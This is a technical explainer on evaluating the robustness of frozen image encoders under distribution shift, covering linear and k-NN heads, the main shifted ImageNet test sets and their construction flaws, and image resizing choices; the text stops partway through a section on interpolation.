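# Measuring the out-of-distribution robustness of frozen image encoders with shifted test sets

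## What is measured when a frozen encoder is tested on shifted images

An image encoder is a neural network that turns a picture into a list of numbers, called features. Companies and universities train encoders on very large image collections, and other people reuse the features for tasks such as naming the object in a photograph or finding similar pictures. Many of these users freeze the encoder, meaning they leave its weights unchanged, and train only a small classifier, called the head, on its features.

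The images a frozen encoder is used on seldom match the ones its head was fitted on. Some are blurry, some are drawings, and some show objects in unusual positions, such as a chair lying on its side. To measure how much accuracy remains on such images, researchers fit a head on ordinary photographs, nearly always those of ImageNet-1k (a labelled collection with 1,000 classes), and then count its correct answers on the shifted test sets without refitting anything. The score depends on both the encoder and the head, but people mostly want to read it as a measure of the encoder alone, which causes much of the trouble with these scores.

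### One photograph, from pixels to class

*DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) describes an encoder from Meta with 6.7 billion weights. Suppose a user wants it to recognise a goldfish in a photograph 640 pixels wide and 480 high. The user first enlarges the photograph until its shorter side is 512 pixels, then crops it to the central square. This leaves 512 × 512 pixels with three colour values each, or 786,432 numbers.

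The encoder is a vision transformer, a type of network that processes an image as small squares. Here each square measures 16 × 16 pixels, so the image has 32 × 32 = 1,024 squares. The network keeps a vector for each square, called a patch token, and an extra vector, called the CLS token, that summarises the whole image. Forty successive blocks of computation update all these vectors. The 4,096 numbers in the final CLS token are the features of the goldfish photograph.

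A head turns the encoder's 4,096 output numbers into a predicted class, such as "goldfish". The most common head is the linear probe. *A Mixed Diet Makes DINO An Omnivorous Vision Encoder* (2026) gives the usual definition, which is one linear layer that maps the D numbers of the feature vector to K = 1,000 classes, on top of a frozen "backbone" (another word for the encoder). If z is the feature vector, the probe computes s = Wz + b, where W is a table of 1,000 × 4,096 weights and b holds one constant per class. The prediction is the class with the highest of the 1,000 scores in s. Fitting the probe means finding W and b, which together hold about 4.1 million numbers, far fewer than the 6.7 billion that stay frozen in the encoder.

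A k-NN classifier needs no trained weights. It uses a bank of features that the encoder has computed from labelled images. To classify the goldfish photograph, it finds the k stored vectors most similar to the photograph's and takes a vote among their labels. *λ-JEPA Spectral Anti-Collapse Regularization for Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) uses k = 200 on a 100-class portion of ImageNet with 500 training images per class, so the bank holds 50,000 vectors. The usual weight for each vote is exp(similarity / temperature), which makes closer neighbours count for more. At that paper's temperature of 0.1, a neighbour with similarity 0.8 has about 7.4 times the weight of one with similarity 0.6.

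The choice of head can change which encoder scores higher. Siméoni and colleagues trained trial versions of their encoder on different image collections and scored each on ordinary ImageNet photographs with both kinds of head. The version trained on raw web images reached 80.1% with k-NN and 84.8% with a linear probe, while the version trained on images picked by clustering reached 79.4% and 85.4%. The order reverses, but both gaps are under one point, so this is weak evidence.

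### Distribution shift in symbols

Let x stand for an image and y for its correct label. P(x, y) is the probability of meeting a given pair of image and label in the data used for fitting, and Q(x, y) is the same probability in the data used for testing. A distribution shift is any difference between P and Q. With f for the encoder and c for the head, the prediction for an image is c(f(x)), and the quantity of interest is

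acc(f, c; Q) = the probability that c(f(x)) = y when (x, y) comes from Q.

Researchers estimate accuracy on shifted images by the share of correct answers on a finite test set. They compare it with the clean accuracy, acc(f, c; P), which they estimate on the held-out ImageNet validation images.

A joint probability splits into two factors, P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x): how often an image occurs, and which label is right for it. In the special case of covariate shift only the first factor changes, so Q(x) differs from P(x) while Q(y | x) = P(y | x). A pencil drawing of a goldfish hardly ever turns up in ImageNet and turns up routinely in ImageNet-Sketch, a test set of sketches, but the right answer is "goldfish" in both. This is the case that most shifted test sets aim at, because a wrong answer then has to do with how the picture looks and not with a new rule about what counts as right. (Strictly,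 the equality is an assumption about how people use words. ImageNet can hardly supply evidence about the labels of pictures that it does not contain.)

Real test sets only approximate covariate shift. ImageNet-R, which consists of paintings, toys, origami and other renditions, covers 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so the label proportions change along with the images. ReaL, which researchers often list in the same table, is the reverse of covariate shift because it pairs the original validation images with new labels.

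### The procedure in four steps

The protocol in *DINOv3* is a clean instance of the common procedure.

1. **Fit the head on the ImageNet training images.** The encoder supplies the features and does not change. Mitrovic, McWilliams and colleagues (2020), in *Representation Learning via Invariant Causal Mechanisms*, held even the batch statistics fixed, the running averages with which some networks rescale their internal values.
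2. **Choose the settings on the ImageNet validation images.** Siméoni and colleagues tried 15 learning rates with two strengths of weight decay (a penalty on large weights), which makes 30 candidate heads per encoder, and kept the one with the best validation accuracy.
3. **Freeze everything.** From here on the head is as fixed as the encoder.
4. **Score each shifted set as an extra test set.** The same head labels every image in it. For most sets the result is top-1 accuracy, the share of images whose highest-scoring class is correct. ImageNet-C, a set of artificially corrupted images, has an error score of its own.

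The important differences in practice are in the second step. Mitrovic and colleagues did not train their head on corrupted images, but they tried 72 combinations of settings and kept the one that performed best on four extra types of corruption, among them speckle noise and spatter, which ImageNet-C supplies for this purpose. This is legitimate because they disclosed it, but the resulting score measures something different from the score of a head chosen on clean images, so the two should not be reported in the same column.

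Choosing settings on the validation images also slightly inflates clean accuracy, since the same images are usually used to measure it. For example, *Self-Distillation of Hidden Layers for Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2026) reports the best of 25 settings on the same images used to select that setting. The shifted sets avoid this bias as long as nobody looks at them before step four.

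### Out of whose distribution?

Every score depends on two training sets, the head's and the encoder's, and authors often don't say which one "out-of-distribution" refers to. The head is trained on ImageNet-1k with its labels, but the encoder may have been trained on entirely different data. For the DINOv3 encoder, Siméoni and colleagues selected 1,689 million images from a pool of about 17 billion public Instagram pictures, added pictures resembling those in chosen datasets, and mixed in several public collections. One of these collections was ImageNet-1k, and batches containing only its images made up 10% of the training.

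A sketch of a goldfish is therefore outside the distribution on which the head was fitted. It may not be outside the encoder's training distribution, because the pool contains billions of web pictures. In this kind of test, "out-of-distribution" normally means outside the head's distribution. The same labels are used even where no head is fitted. For example, *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) lists ImageNet as "in-distribution" and its variants as "out-of-distribution" for CLIP, which OpenAI trained on pictures with captions.

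Some papers instead call images out-of-distribution when they differ from the encoder's training images but not from the classifier's. *VISReg* (2026), for example, counts galaxy images, chest X-rays and close-ups of textures among its out-of-distribution benchmarks, but fits a new linear classifier for each. The resulting score measures how well the encoder's features transfer to a new task with fresh labels. It doesn't measure how well an already fitted classifier works on shifted images.

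How much can the head distort the picture of the encoder? Shi, Torr and colleagues (2022), in *How Robust is Unsupervised Representation Learning to Distribution Shift?*, built a case where it distorts nearly everything. Each of their images joins a handwritten digit to a small photograph of a vehicle. In the data for fitting, a 0 always accompanies a car and a 1 always accompanies a plane. In the shifted data the pairing is random. They trained encoders on the first kind of data, some with labels and some without, then gave each encoder two heads: c, fitted on the matched images, and c′, fitted on images with random pairing. The difference between the two on shifted test images is what they call the linear head bias:

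b = acc(f, c′; Q) − acc(f, c; Q).

With the refitted head, the three self-supervised encoders (trained without labels, on tasks made from the images themselves) named the vehicle correctly 86.1% of the time on average, and the supervised encoder did so 51.5% of the time. Subtracting the reported biases of 34.8 and 0.8 points gives the scores with the ordinary head, which are about 51% for both, where guessing gives 50%. The self-supervised features still contained the information about the vehicle, but the ordinary head relied on the digit instead. The usual procedure would therefore have given very different encoders nearly the same score.

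Shi and colleagues conclude that refitting the head on a little shifted data should become standard. *DINOv3* and most other encoder papers have kept the ImageNet head, and there is a decent reason to. Refitting needs labelled examples of the shift, which a user who unexpectedly encounters fog or a new camera does not have, and the ordinary score describes that user's situation. The digit experiment is also extreme by design, so its 35-point bias is no guide to what happens on ImageNet-R. Still, a low score may come from features that lost the relevant information or from a head that never learned to use it, and the score alone does not show which. For this reason, *On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations* (2023) tests both with the downstream network unchanged and with that network retrained after the shift.

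Out-of-distribution detection and adversarial robustness are related topics that share some of this vocabulary. Out-of-distribution detection means flagging that an image is unfamiliar, whereas here the classifier has to name the object regardless. Adversarial robustness is resistance to small pixel changes that an attacker computes to force a mistake. The shifted images used here are not computed against the encoder under test. The names of the test sets in a results table are not enough to tell which topic it covers. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026), which is about adversarial robustness, also uses ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet, and the "A" in ImageNet-A stands for "adversarial" although its images are unaltered photographs that standard models misclassify.

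### From supervised classifiers to a standard table

Researchers designed these test sets for supervised classifiers, which learn features and classes together from labelled images, and only later used them on frozen encoders. ImageNet-C, ImageNet-V2 (a fresh collection of photographs for the same classes), ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet date from 2019, and ImageNet-R from 2020. The ImageNet-C score still reflects this original purpose, because it divides a model's errors by those of AlexNet, a supervised network from 2012.

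In 2020 Mitrovic and colleagues applied two of these sets to self-supervised features. They trained a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, on ImageNet images without labels using a method they called ReLIC, then froze it and fitted a linear head. On ImageNet-C their best version had a mean corruption error of 70.8, against 76.7 for a supervised ResNet-50 (lower is better). On ImageNet-R it got 76.2% of the images wrong, against 63.9% for the supervised network. Training the encoder without labels seemed to help with noise and simulated weather such as fog and snow, but to hurt on paintings and toys. The ReLIC network did slightly better than the supervised one on defocus blur and worse on the other three kinds of blur.

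Two years later, the deficit on ImageNet-R had disappeared. In *Pushing the Limits of Self-Supervised ResNets*, Tomasev, Bica and colleagues (2022) tested a successor, RELICv2, on five sets. They classed ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-C under "robustness" and ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet under "OOD generalization", a division that later authors have not kept. On ImageNet-R, they reported 23.9% accuracy for RELICv2 and 24.0% for a supervised ResNet-50. The supervised baseline's 2020 error rate of 63.9% corresponds to an accuracy of 36.1%, so its reported accuracy fell by twelve points between the two papers. The figures for the self-supervised methods that appear in both papers agree to the decimal. One possible cause of the drop is a difference in the permitted answers, since choosing among only the 200 classes of ImageNet-R is easier than choosing among all 1,000.

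By 2025 the test had become a routine part of presenting a new encoder. Siméoni and colleagues report scores on clean ImageNet, V2, ReaL, R, Sketch, A, C and ObjectNet for nine encoders that they evaluated under one protocol. Three more rows in their table give published results for large supervised models, which they mark as not directly comparable because those results used a slightly different protocol.

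## Choosing the shifted test sets

Papers that present a new encoder nearly always take their robustness scores from the same six test sets: ImageNet-V2, ObjectNet, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-C. All six use some or all of ImageNet's classes, but their images come from very different sources. Some contain newly downloaded pictures, some contain photographs that people were paid to take, and ImageNet-C contains existing ImageNet photographs altered by a program. How a test set was built affects how much of a low score is due to the encoder.

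The ordinary ImageNet validation set has 50,000 photographs, 50 for each class.

| Test set | Images | Classes | What changes | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 10,000 | 1,000 | the photographs and the annotators | photo source, period, instructions |
| ObjectNet | 50,000 | 313 (113 shared with ImageNet) | background, rotation, viewpoint | real photographs of objects |
| ImageNet-R | 30,000 | 200 | art, cartoons and toys replace photographs | the meaning of each class |
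| ImageNet-Sketch | about 50,000 | 1,000 | sketches replace photographs | classes, images per class |
| ImageNet-A | 7,500 | 200 | only photographs that fooled a ResNet-50 | unaltered photographs |
| ImageNet-C | 3,750,000 (75 versions of 50,000) | 1,000 | pixel values | the underlying photographs and labels |
| ReaL | the validation images | 1,000 | labels | every pixel |

ObjectNet shares only 113 classes with ImageNet, and an ImageNet head can't predict the others. That leaves roughly 18,000 usable images if the classes are of similar size.

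### ImageNet-V2

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested whether models had adapted to the particular validation images that researchers had reused for almost a decade. They built a new validation set, following the original procedure as closely as they could. They collected candidate images from Flickr, which ImageNet had also used, and kept to uploads from a similar period. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk then saw grids of 48 candidates and selected every image that showed a given class. The instructions, like ImageNet's, told them to ignore clutter and avoid drawings and paintings. At least ten workers judged each image, and its selection frequency is the share of them who selected it.

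The team assembled three versions from this one pool, each with ten images per class. MatchedFrequency matches the distribution of selection frequencies in ImageNet's own validation set, class by class. If 40% of ImageNet's goldfish pictures had frequencies between 0.6 and 0.8, so would four of the ten new ones. Threshold0.7 takes images with a frequency of at least 0.7, and TopImages takes the ten images with the highest frequencies in each class. Compared with the original validation set, average top-1 accuracy fell by 11.8 points on MatchedFrequency and by 3.2 on Threshold0.7, and it rose by 2.1 on TopImages. The team had reviewed all three versions by hand and removed wrong images, so label errors are unlikely to explain this 14-point range. The range is about as large as the accuracy gap between the weakest and strongest convolutional networks they tested, excluding AlexNet and networks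 with similar accuracy.

"ImageNet-V2" on its own normally means MatchedFrequency, but a results table should still name the version, because the choice affects the results more than most differences between encoders do.

The order of the models hardly changed on the new images, and a straight line describes the relation well:

accuracy on V2 = 1.11 × accuracy on ImageNet − 20.2 points.

A model with 80% accuracy on ImageNet would get about 68.6% on the new images. Because the slope is above 1, better models lose slightly less accuracy. If years of tuning on the old validation images had produced gains that didn't carry over to new ones, later models should have lost more. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder, but could not say how.

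### The dispute over selection frequency

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traced much of the drop to the matching step. A selection frequency from ten workers is a noisy estimate of the frequency that a very large number of workers would give. This noise averages out over many images, but it causes bias when someone uses the estimates to choose images.

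They explain this with coins. Pile A holds rigged coins that always land heads, and pile B holds fair ones. Someone flips every coin ten times and, to match pile A, keeps only the coins from B that landed heads every time. About one fair coin in a thousand passes. The selected coins have the same record as the rigged ones, but they are still fair, so another ten flips would almost certainly include some tails.

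The Flickr candidates correspond to pile B. ImageNet's images had already passed one round of selection, while the candidate pool still contained many doubtful pictures. When a candidate and an ImageNet image both have a reading of 0.75, the candidate's reading is more likely to be an overestimate. Matching on readings therefore fills the new set with images whose true frequencies are too low.

A simplified model gives the size of the effect. Let p₁ be the distribution of true selection frequencies in ImageNet, p_F the distribution in the Flickr pool, and n the number of workers per image. If p₁ is a Beta(α + 1, β) distribution and p_F a Beta(α, β) distribution, the matched set follows

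n / (n + α + β) · p₁ + (α + β) / (n + α + β) · p_F.

With α = β = 2 and ten workers, the mixture is 71% ImageNet and 29% unfiltered Flickr. Forty workers would bring the ImageNet share to 91%, and no finite number brings it to 100%. (The values of α and β are only illustrative.)

Engstrom and colleagues then remeasured the frequencies with 40 workers per image. The original images averaged 85.2% and the V2 images 80.7%, compared with the 71% and 73% that Recht and colleagues had found. Both averages probably rose because the workers were paid better and needed a good approval record. The workers could not tell which set an image belonged to, so these changes should hardly affect the difference between the sets.

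The last step was to estimate what accuracy on V2 would be if its true selection frequencies matched ImageNet's. Reweighting V2 by the new readings reduced the average gap across models from 11.7 ± 1.0 points to 5.7, but some bias remained because those readings are noisy too. The jackknife, a standard correction that recomputes an estimate with one annotator left out at a time, gave a gap of 4.6 points, and a fitted statistical model of the true frequencies gave 3.6 ± 1.5. By that last estimate, about 8 of the original 12 points came from the matching.

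The mechanism is better supported than the figure of 3.6, which depends on the assumed shape of the distributions. Some of the best evidence for the mechanism uses only the original annotations, so new workers and new pay cannot explain it. When Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching with five of the original annotations per image instead of ten, the accuracy gap grew from 12 to 14 points, as expected if noise is the cause. They also name two sources of bias they did not model. Some workers are stricter than others, and standards may have drifted in the years between the two collections. Either could explain more of the remaining gap.

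After the correction, it is also no longer clear that better models lose less accuracy on the new test set, as Recht and colleagues argued. The slope of the line relating accuracy on the two test sets falls from 1.13 ± 0.05 to 1.01 ± 0.09. There is still no sign that gains on the original test set fail to carry over to the new one, which the replication was designed to detect.

Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), a group that included all four makers of ImageNet-V2, came closest to responding in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*. They do not discuss the correction, but they ran a relevant test. Five trained people labelled 1,000 images from each set, and an answer counted as correct if it named anything valid in the picture. Their accuracies on the two sets differed by less than one point. Under the same scoring, a ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 84.2% to 75.7% and the best network's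 from 95.5% to 89.6%. All 72 networks tested lost between 5 and 8 points.

The five people were among the paper's authors, and three of them had reviewed the test images months earlier. The other two had not, and their gaps were just as small. Each human score has a sampling error of one to two points, so a small drop could have gone unnoticed, but not a drop of 8 points.

These findings are compatible. A worker skimming a grid of 48 pictures may pass over an image that a trained person gets right, since the trained people in this study typically spent 26 seconds on each picture. V2 can therefore contain harder images than ImageNet, as Engstrom and colleagues argue, even if people can overcome the extra difficulty and networks cannot. But the full 12-point drop can no longer be attributed to using fresh photographs from the same source. This matters less than it seems for comparing encoders,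 since they are all tested on the same images.

A third explanation is that some images have several valid labels, but ordinary top-1 scoring accepts only one. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) cites hand-labelled samples in which 30.0% of ImageNet's images and 34.4% of V2's had more than one valid label, and argues that the difference contributes to the drop. This can explain only part of the drop, because the networks that Shankar and colleagues tested still lost 5 to 8 points when every valid label counted.

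### ObjectNet

Photographs on the web show objects the way people like to photograph them. Chairs, for example, are upright and usually in a room. A classifier can exploit these patterns without recognising the object itself. To remove them, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) built *ObjectNet* from new photographs, which crowd workers took with randomly chosen backgrounds, object rotations and viewpoints. They published no training set, to discourage people from fitting models to the new style.

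ObjectNet's pictures are easier than ImageNet's in one respect, because the objects are mostly centred and nothing hides them. But accuracy fell by 40 to 45 points for the networks of the time. The choice of classes explains little of this drop, because the 113 shared classes are only slightly harder than the average ImageNet class. Label problems explain at most part of it. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) notes that a later audit pointed to possible label problems in ObjectNet and still found a substantial drop after allowing for them.

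ObjectNet changes background, rotation and viewpoint together, so a single accuracy figure cannot separate their effects. An encoder that is accurate on unusual backgrounds but not on overturned chairs may get the same score as one with the opposite weakness.

### ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch

Both sets replace photographs with depictions, which ImageNet's annotation instructions had excluded. In *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019) made ImageNet-Sketch because they suspected that convolutional networks rely on colour and fine texture. A black-and-white sketch has little of either but keeps the outline. They searched Google Images for "sketch of" followed by each class name and removed unsuitable results by hand, leaving about 50 per class.

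ImageNet-R covers a wider range of styles and fewer classes. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020) describes collecting images through Flickr searches such as "lighthouse cartoon" and having Mechanical Turk workers select the results that showed a lighthouse. The set was restricted to 200 classes partly because some objects have few renditions (radiators are harder to find than strawberries). The restriction also protected label quality, since with all 1,000 classes annotators would have had to tell a cartoon Norwich terrier from a cartoon Norfolk terrier.

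ImageNet-Sketch includes ImageNet's terrier breeds. A rough drawing may not show enough detail to tell them apart, so some errors on ImageNet-Sketch are probably unavoidable for any encoder. Mistakes on ImageNet-R tend to be cruder, because its makers chose classes for which a wrong answer would be obviously wrong. However, an ImageNet-R score doesn't measure performance on the other 800 ImageNet classes.

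The two sets are not independent tests. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) reports that ImageNet-R includes line drawings from Wang and colleagues, so the two sets probably share some pictures.

### ImageNet-A and its filter

The photographs in ImageNet-A are those that survived a filter. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019) describes the procedure:

1. Download many labelled photographs of a class from iNaturalist (a site where people share sightings of plants and animals), Flickr and other sources.
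2. Run ResNet-50 classifiers on them and delete every image that they classify correctly.
3. Delete also the images to which a ResNet-50 gave the correct class more than 15% confidence, even though its first choice was wrong.

The filter kept 8,925 of the 81,413 dragonfly photographs, or 11%. *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021) reports that manual cleaning then removed pictures that contained several objects, and that the full set has 7,500 images in 200 classes.

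This procedure, called adversarial filtering, ties the test to one network. The ResNet-50s used for filtering score zero on the remaining images by construction. Another network that makes similar mistakes will also score near zero, even if it generally handles unfamiliar photographs well, because the filter has removed the photographs it would have classified correctly.

Taori and colleagues saw the effect of this filter when they plotted ImageNet-A accuracy against ordinary ImageNet accuracy for a large collection of models. The points form a bent line with its knee at the accuracy of ResNet-50. Below the knee, models score close to chance, which is 0.5% with 200 classes. Above it, each extra percentage point on ImageNet comes with at least 8 more on ImageNet-A. Test sets without such a filter show a smaller initial drop in accuracy and slower gains afterwards.

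They compare this with Swag, a language test that its makers filtered in the same way. The best model scored 59% on Swag at publication, and two months later BERT, a new kind of model, scored 86%. In both cases, filtering produced a set that was hard for the existing models but much easier for the next ones.

Among frozen encoders, ImageNet-A is least reliable for comparing a ResNet-50 with a vision transformer. The ResNet-50 has the same architecture as the model used to filter the test images, and if it was also trained on ImageNet, it probably shares many of that model's mistakes. A transformer trained on other data may share fewer, so a 30-point gap between the two on ImageNet-A could overstate the difference in robustness by an unknown amount. Comparisons among large transformers are less affected because none of them closely resembles the filter model.

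ImageNet-O, which the same paper introduced, tests out-of-distribution detection. Its images come from outside ImageNet's classes, so an ImageNet head cannot classify them correctly.

### ImageNet-C

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, wanted to measure the effect of everyday image damage. They ran 15 corruption programs over the validation images:

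- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- blur: defocus, glass, motion and zoom blur
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression.

Each of the 15 corruption types comes at five levels of severity, so every photograph has 75 damaged versions. Some papers give the number of types as 19. *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?* (2025) is one of them, but it names only 15. The higher figure presumably includes the four extra corruptions that the makers set aside for choosing settings.

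Gaussian noise is the simplest to write down. Put each colour value x of each pixel on a scale from 0 (none of that colour) to 1 (the maximum). The corrupted value is

x′ = min(1, max(0, x + σz)),

where z is a fresh random number from the standard normal distribution and σ sets the strength. In the released code σ is 0.08 at severity 1 and 0.38 at severity 5. Take a stored value of 200 out of 255, so x = 0.784, and suppose that z = 1.2. At severity 1 the result is 0.880, or about 224 out of 255. At severity 5 the sum is 1.240, which the formula cuts to 1, so the stored value becomes 255. Had z been −1.2, the value at severity 5 would have dropped to about 84. Neighbouring pixels get unrelated draws, so fine texture soon disappears in the noise while large shapes remain visible.

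ImageNet-C gives the cleanest comparison of the six. Every corrupted image has an uncorrupted version with the same label, so neither the choice of pictures nor the choice of classes can explain a drop in accuracy. However, the distributed images are JPEG files, so they have all been compressed as well as corrupted. Earlier work had found that this compression confounds the results, so Taori and colleagues ran each corruption both in memory and from saved files.

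The selection of corruptions is also lopsided. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) points out that ImageNet-C has three types of noise and four types of blur but no occlusion, translation or rotation. Noise and blur make up 7 of the 15 types, so an encoder that handles them well can get a good average while doing poorly on fog.

### ReaL as a check on the labels

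*Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) reports that ReaL's new labels remove more than half of the original labelling mistakes. ReaL belongs in the same table as the shifted sets because the head learned from ImageNet's original labels, and some of its clean accuracy may come from reproducing the labelling habits and errors in them.

Pictures with several objects are the main problem. A desk photograph may show a screen, a keyboard and a mouse, which are all ImageNet classes, but only one label counts as correct. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) reports that networks did much worse on such pictures than on others, but nearly all of the difference disappeared when any object in the picture was accepted as an answer. For 650 of the 2,156 pictures with several objects, most annotators chose a main object that differed from the ImageNet label.

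Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) found even more faults in the most thorough relabelling so far, *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*. They judge about 12% of the original validation labels to be wrong. They also find that 33.3% of the images have several valid labels and 3.8% contain no ImageNet object. With their labels, supervised classifiers gain at most 1.2 points, while multimodal language models, which never had to fit ImageNet's labels in the same way, gain 5 to 6. The supervised classifiers probably gain less because they had already learned some of the old labelling habits.

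ReaL changes the labels but not the images, so if two encoders rank differently on clean accuracy and ReaL, the labels must be the cause. If an encoder leads by one point on the old labels but not on ReaL, its lead is a poor basis for any claim about robustness. Results tables don't usually include scores on corrected labels for the shifted sets, although Volkov and colleagues find that ImageNet's faults carry over into the sets derived from it. ImageNet-C clearly inherits them, since it reuses the validation images and their labels.

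### Newer sets and the gaps they fill

Several later sets address a specific shortcoming of the original six. *The Many Faces of Robustness* introduced both ImageNet-R and Real Blurry Images, a set of photographs with real blur, whereas ImageNet-C has only simulated blur. Two sets of video frames, ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust, test whether a prediction holds despite the tiny changes from one frame to the next. Both are small, with 1,109 and 2,530 images in the versions that Taori and colleagues used, and cover only 30 and 24 broad classes.

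*ImageNet-D* (2024) avoids the work of staging and photographing every object, which ObjectNet required, by using Stable Diffusion, a program that generates pictures from text, to produce objects against varied backgrounds. Earlier artificial sets also avoided this work, but their pictures looked artificial. ImageNet-9, for example, cuts objects out and pastes them onto other backgrounds. ImageNet-D was designed to find pictures on which vision models fail, so the caution about ImageNet-A applies here too. Stable Diffusion can also generate a picture that doesn't accurately show the object it was asked for, a problem that photographs of real objects don't have.

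*Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?* uses ImageNet-SCT to test for a narrower fault, the frequency shortcut, in which a model relies on a few bands of coarse or fine pattern that happen to identify a class in the training images. Other test sets include LAION-C, with distortions meant to be rare even on the web, and ImageNet-Hard, which came out of a study of zooming.

### A few different tests or many similar ones

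Averaging over every available test set gives extra weight to any kind of shift that several sets share. Suppose encoder A beats encoder B by 6 points on both ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, which are sets of depictions such as drawings, and loses by 6 on ObjectNet. A leads by 2 points on the mean of all three sets, but the encoders tie if the mean includes only one of the two sets of depictions. A third set of depictions with the same 6-point gap would widen A's lead to 3 points.

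The best evidence on which tests duplicate each other comes from Taori and colleagues, who tested 204 ImageNet models in 213 settings. For each model, they computed how far its accuracy on a shifted set exceeded the value predicted from its clean accuracy. The excess on image corruptions correlated only weakly with the excess on ImageNet-V2 (r = 0.24) and not at all with the excess on ObjectNet (r = −0.01), but it correlated more strongly with the excess on ImageNet-Vid-Robust (r = 0.61). A good ImageNet-C score is therefore no substitute for testing on ObjectNet. Most of these models were supervised classifiers from 2020 or earlier, and the correlations could differ for today's frozen encoders.

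ImageNet-V2 is a special case because, for the standard models in that study, clean accuracy predicted V2 accuracy almost perfectly (r² = 1.00 after rounding). V2 therefore adds little information about an ordinary model, but it takes little compute to run, and an encoder whose V2 accuracy is well below what its clean accuracy predicts deserves a closer look.

A sensible default is ImageNet-V2, ObjectNet, ImageNet-C and one of the two sets of depictions, with ReaL as a check on the labels. ImageNet-R is the better set of depictions for variety of style, and ImageNet-Sketch is better for covering all 1,000 classes. ImageNet-A is worth adding when none of the encoders resembles a ResNet-50. Adding more sets is useful mostly because other papers report them and readers want to compare scores. These extra scores can appear in the table but be left out of the average.

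## Resizing and cropping the images

An image encoder takes square images of a fixed size, but photographs are rarely square, so evaluation code resizes and crops every test image first. Papers often describe this step in half a sentence, but changing it can change an ImageNet-A score by more than ten points, even with the same encoder and photographs.

### Three ways to make a square

For an encoder that takes 224 × 224 pixels, the usual convention is to shrink the photograph until its shorter side measures 256 pixels, then cut out the central 224 × 224. A photograph 500 pixels wide and 375 high shrinks to 341 × 256, and the crop keeps 50,176 of those 87,296 pixels, or about 57% of the picture. Most of the loss is at the left and right edges.

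Some code instead resizes the shorter side directly to 224 pixels, so the central square reaches the top and bottom of the picture. Other code squashes the whole photograph into a square, which keeps the edges but distorts the shapes.

| Method | Share of the picture kept | A ball 150 pixels across becomes |
|---|---|---|
| shorter side to 256, crop to 224 | 57% | 102 × 102 |
| shorter side to 224, crop to 224 | 75% | 90 × 90 |
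| squash to 224 × 224 | 100% | 67 wide, 90 high |

In torchvision, the standard image library for PyTorch, `Resize(256)` sets the shorter side to 256 pixels and keeps the proportions, while `Resize((256, 256))` squashes the image into a square. The example transform in the DINOv3 repository's README uses the second form. If someone copies it and compares the scores with those from a cropping pipeline, the images will differ in both their framing and the shapes of the objects in them.

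Both methods degrade long, narrow photographs most. For a 9:16 phone picture, the usual convention keeps only 43% of the area, and squashing multiplies the width-to-height ratio of objects by 1.8. ObjectNet has many such pictures.

ObjectNet images also need trimming before they are resized, because each file has a red border one pixel wide. The usual convention crops out the border along with a strip of the picture, but the other two methods keep some or all of it. If the code shrinks a picture 1,080 pixels wide to 224, the border would supply roughly a fifth of the outermost column, giving it a faint red tint. The tint may do no harm, but no ImageNet photograph has it, and trimming the border takes one line of code.

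### Files that someone has already cropped

ImageNet-C comes as files already cropped to 224 × 224 pixels. If the evaluation code applies the usual convention, it enlarges each file to 256 × 256 and crops out the central 224 × 224 again. This discards 23% of the remaining area, since (224/256)² = 0.766, and magnifies the rest by 14%, leaving 44% of the 500 × 375 photograph. The mistake is easy to miss because the code still runs and the output has the right shape. It may not lower the score either, because enlarging blends neighbouring pixels, which weakens fine noise.

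Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *ImageNet-Hard*, object even to the first crop, because it sometimes removes the main object before the noise is added. For their own test set, they reran the corruption programs on uncropped photographs. Scores on images regenerated this way are not directly comparable to ordinary ImageNet-C scores, because noise added to a large photograph partly averages out when the code shrinks it, so the same noise setting does less damage.

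For encoders that run at 448 or 512 pixels, the stored files must also be enlarged to 2 or 2.3 times their width and height. Resizing straight to the target avoids the second crop but can't restore detail that the files lack. If an encoder divides its input into a 32 × 32 grid, each square covers 7 × 7 stored pixels of an ImageNet-C picture, but almost 12 × 12 of an uncorrupted 500 × 375 photograph cropped to its full height. If the head was trained on such photographs, the ImageNet-C pictures are blurrier than its training data even before any corruption, and part of its error on them comes from this blur rather than from fog or noise. Enlarging also changes the noise, because each speckle then covers two pixels or more in each direction.

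The effect of enlargement on accuracy can easily be measured separately by shrinking and cropping the clean validation photographs to 224 × 224, enlarging them exactly like the ImageNet-C files, and scoring the encoder on them. Any drop in accuracy compared with the same photographs, framed the same way but at full detail, comes from the lost resolution. Running the encoder at 224 for ImageNet-C alone is also defensible, but it gives a different number, so a results table should state which method was used.

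### Interpolation, antialiasing and decoders

Two programs can agree on every size and crop and still produce different pixels. A resized image needs colour values at positions that fall between the original pixels, and interpolation is the rule that supplies them. Nearest-neighbour interpolation copies the closest original pixel. Bilinear interpolation averages the four surrounding pixels, giving closer ones more weight. If A and B are the upper two pixels and C and D the lower two, a point that lies a fraction u of the way across and v of the way down gets the value

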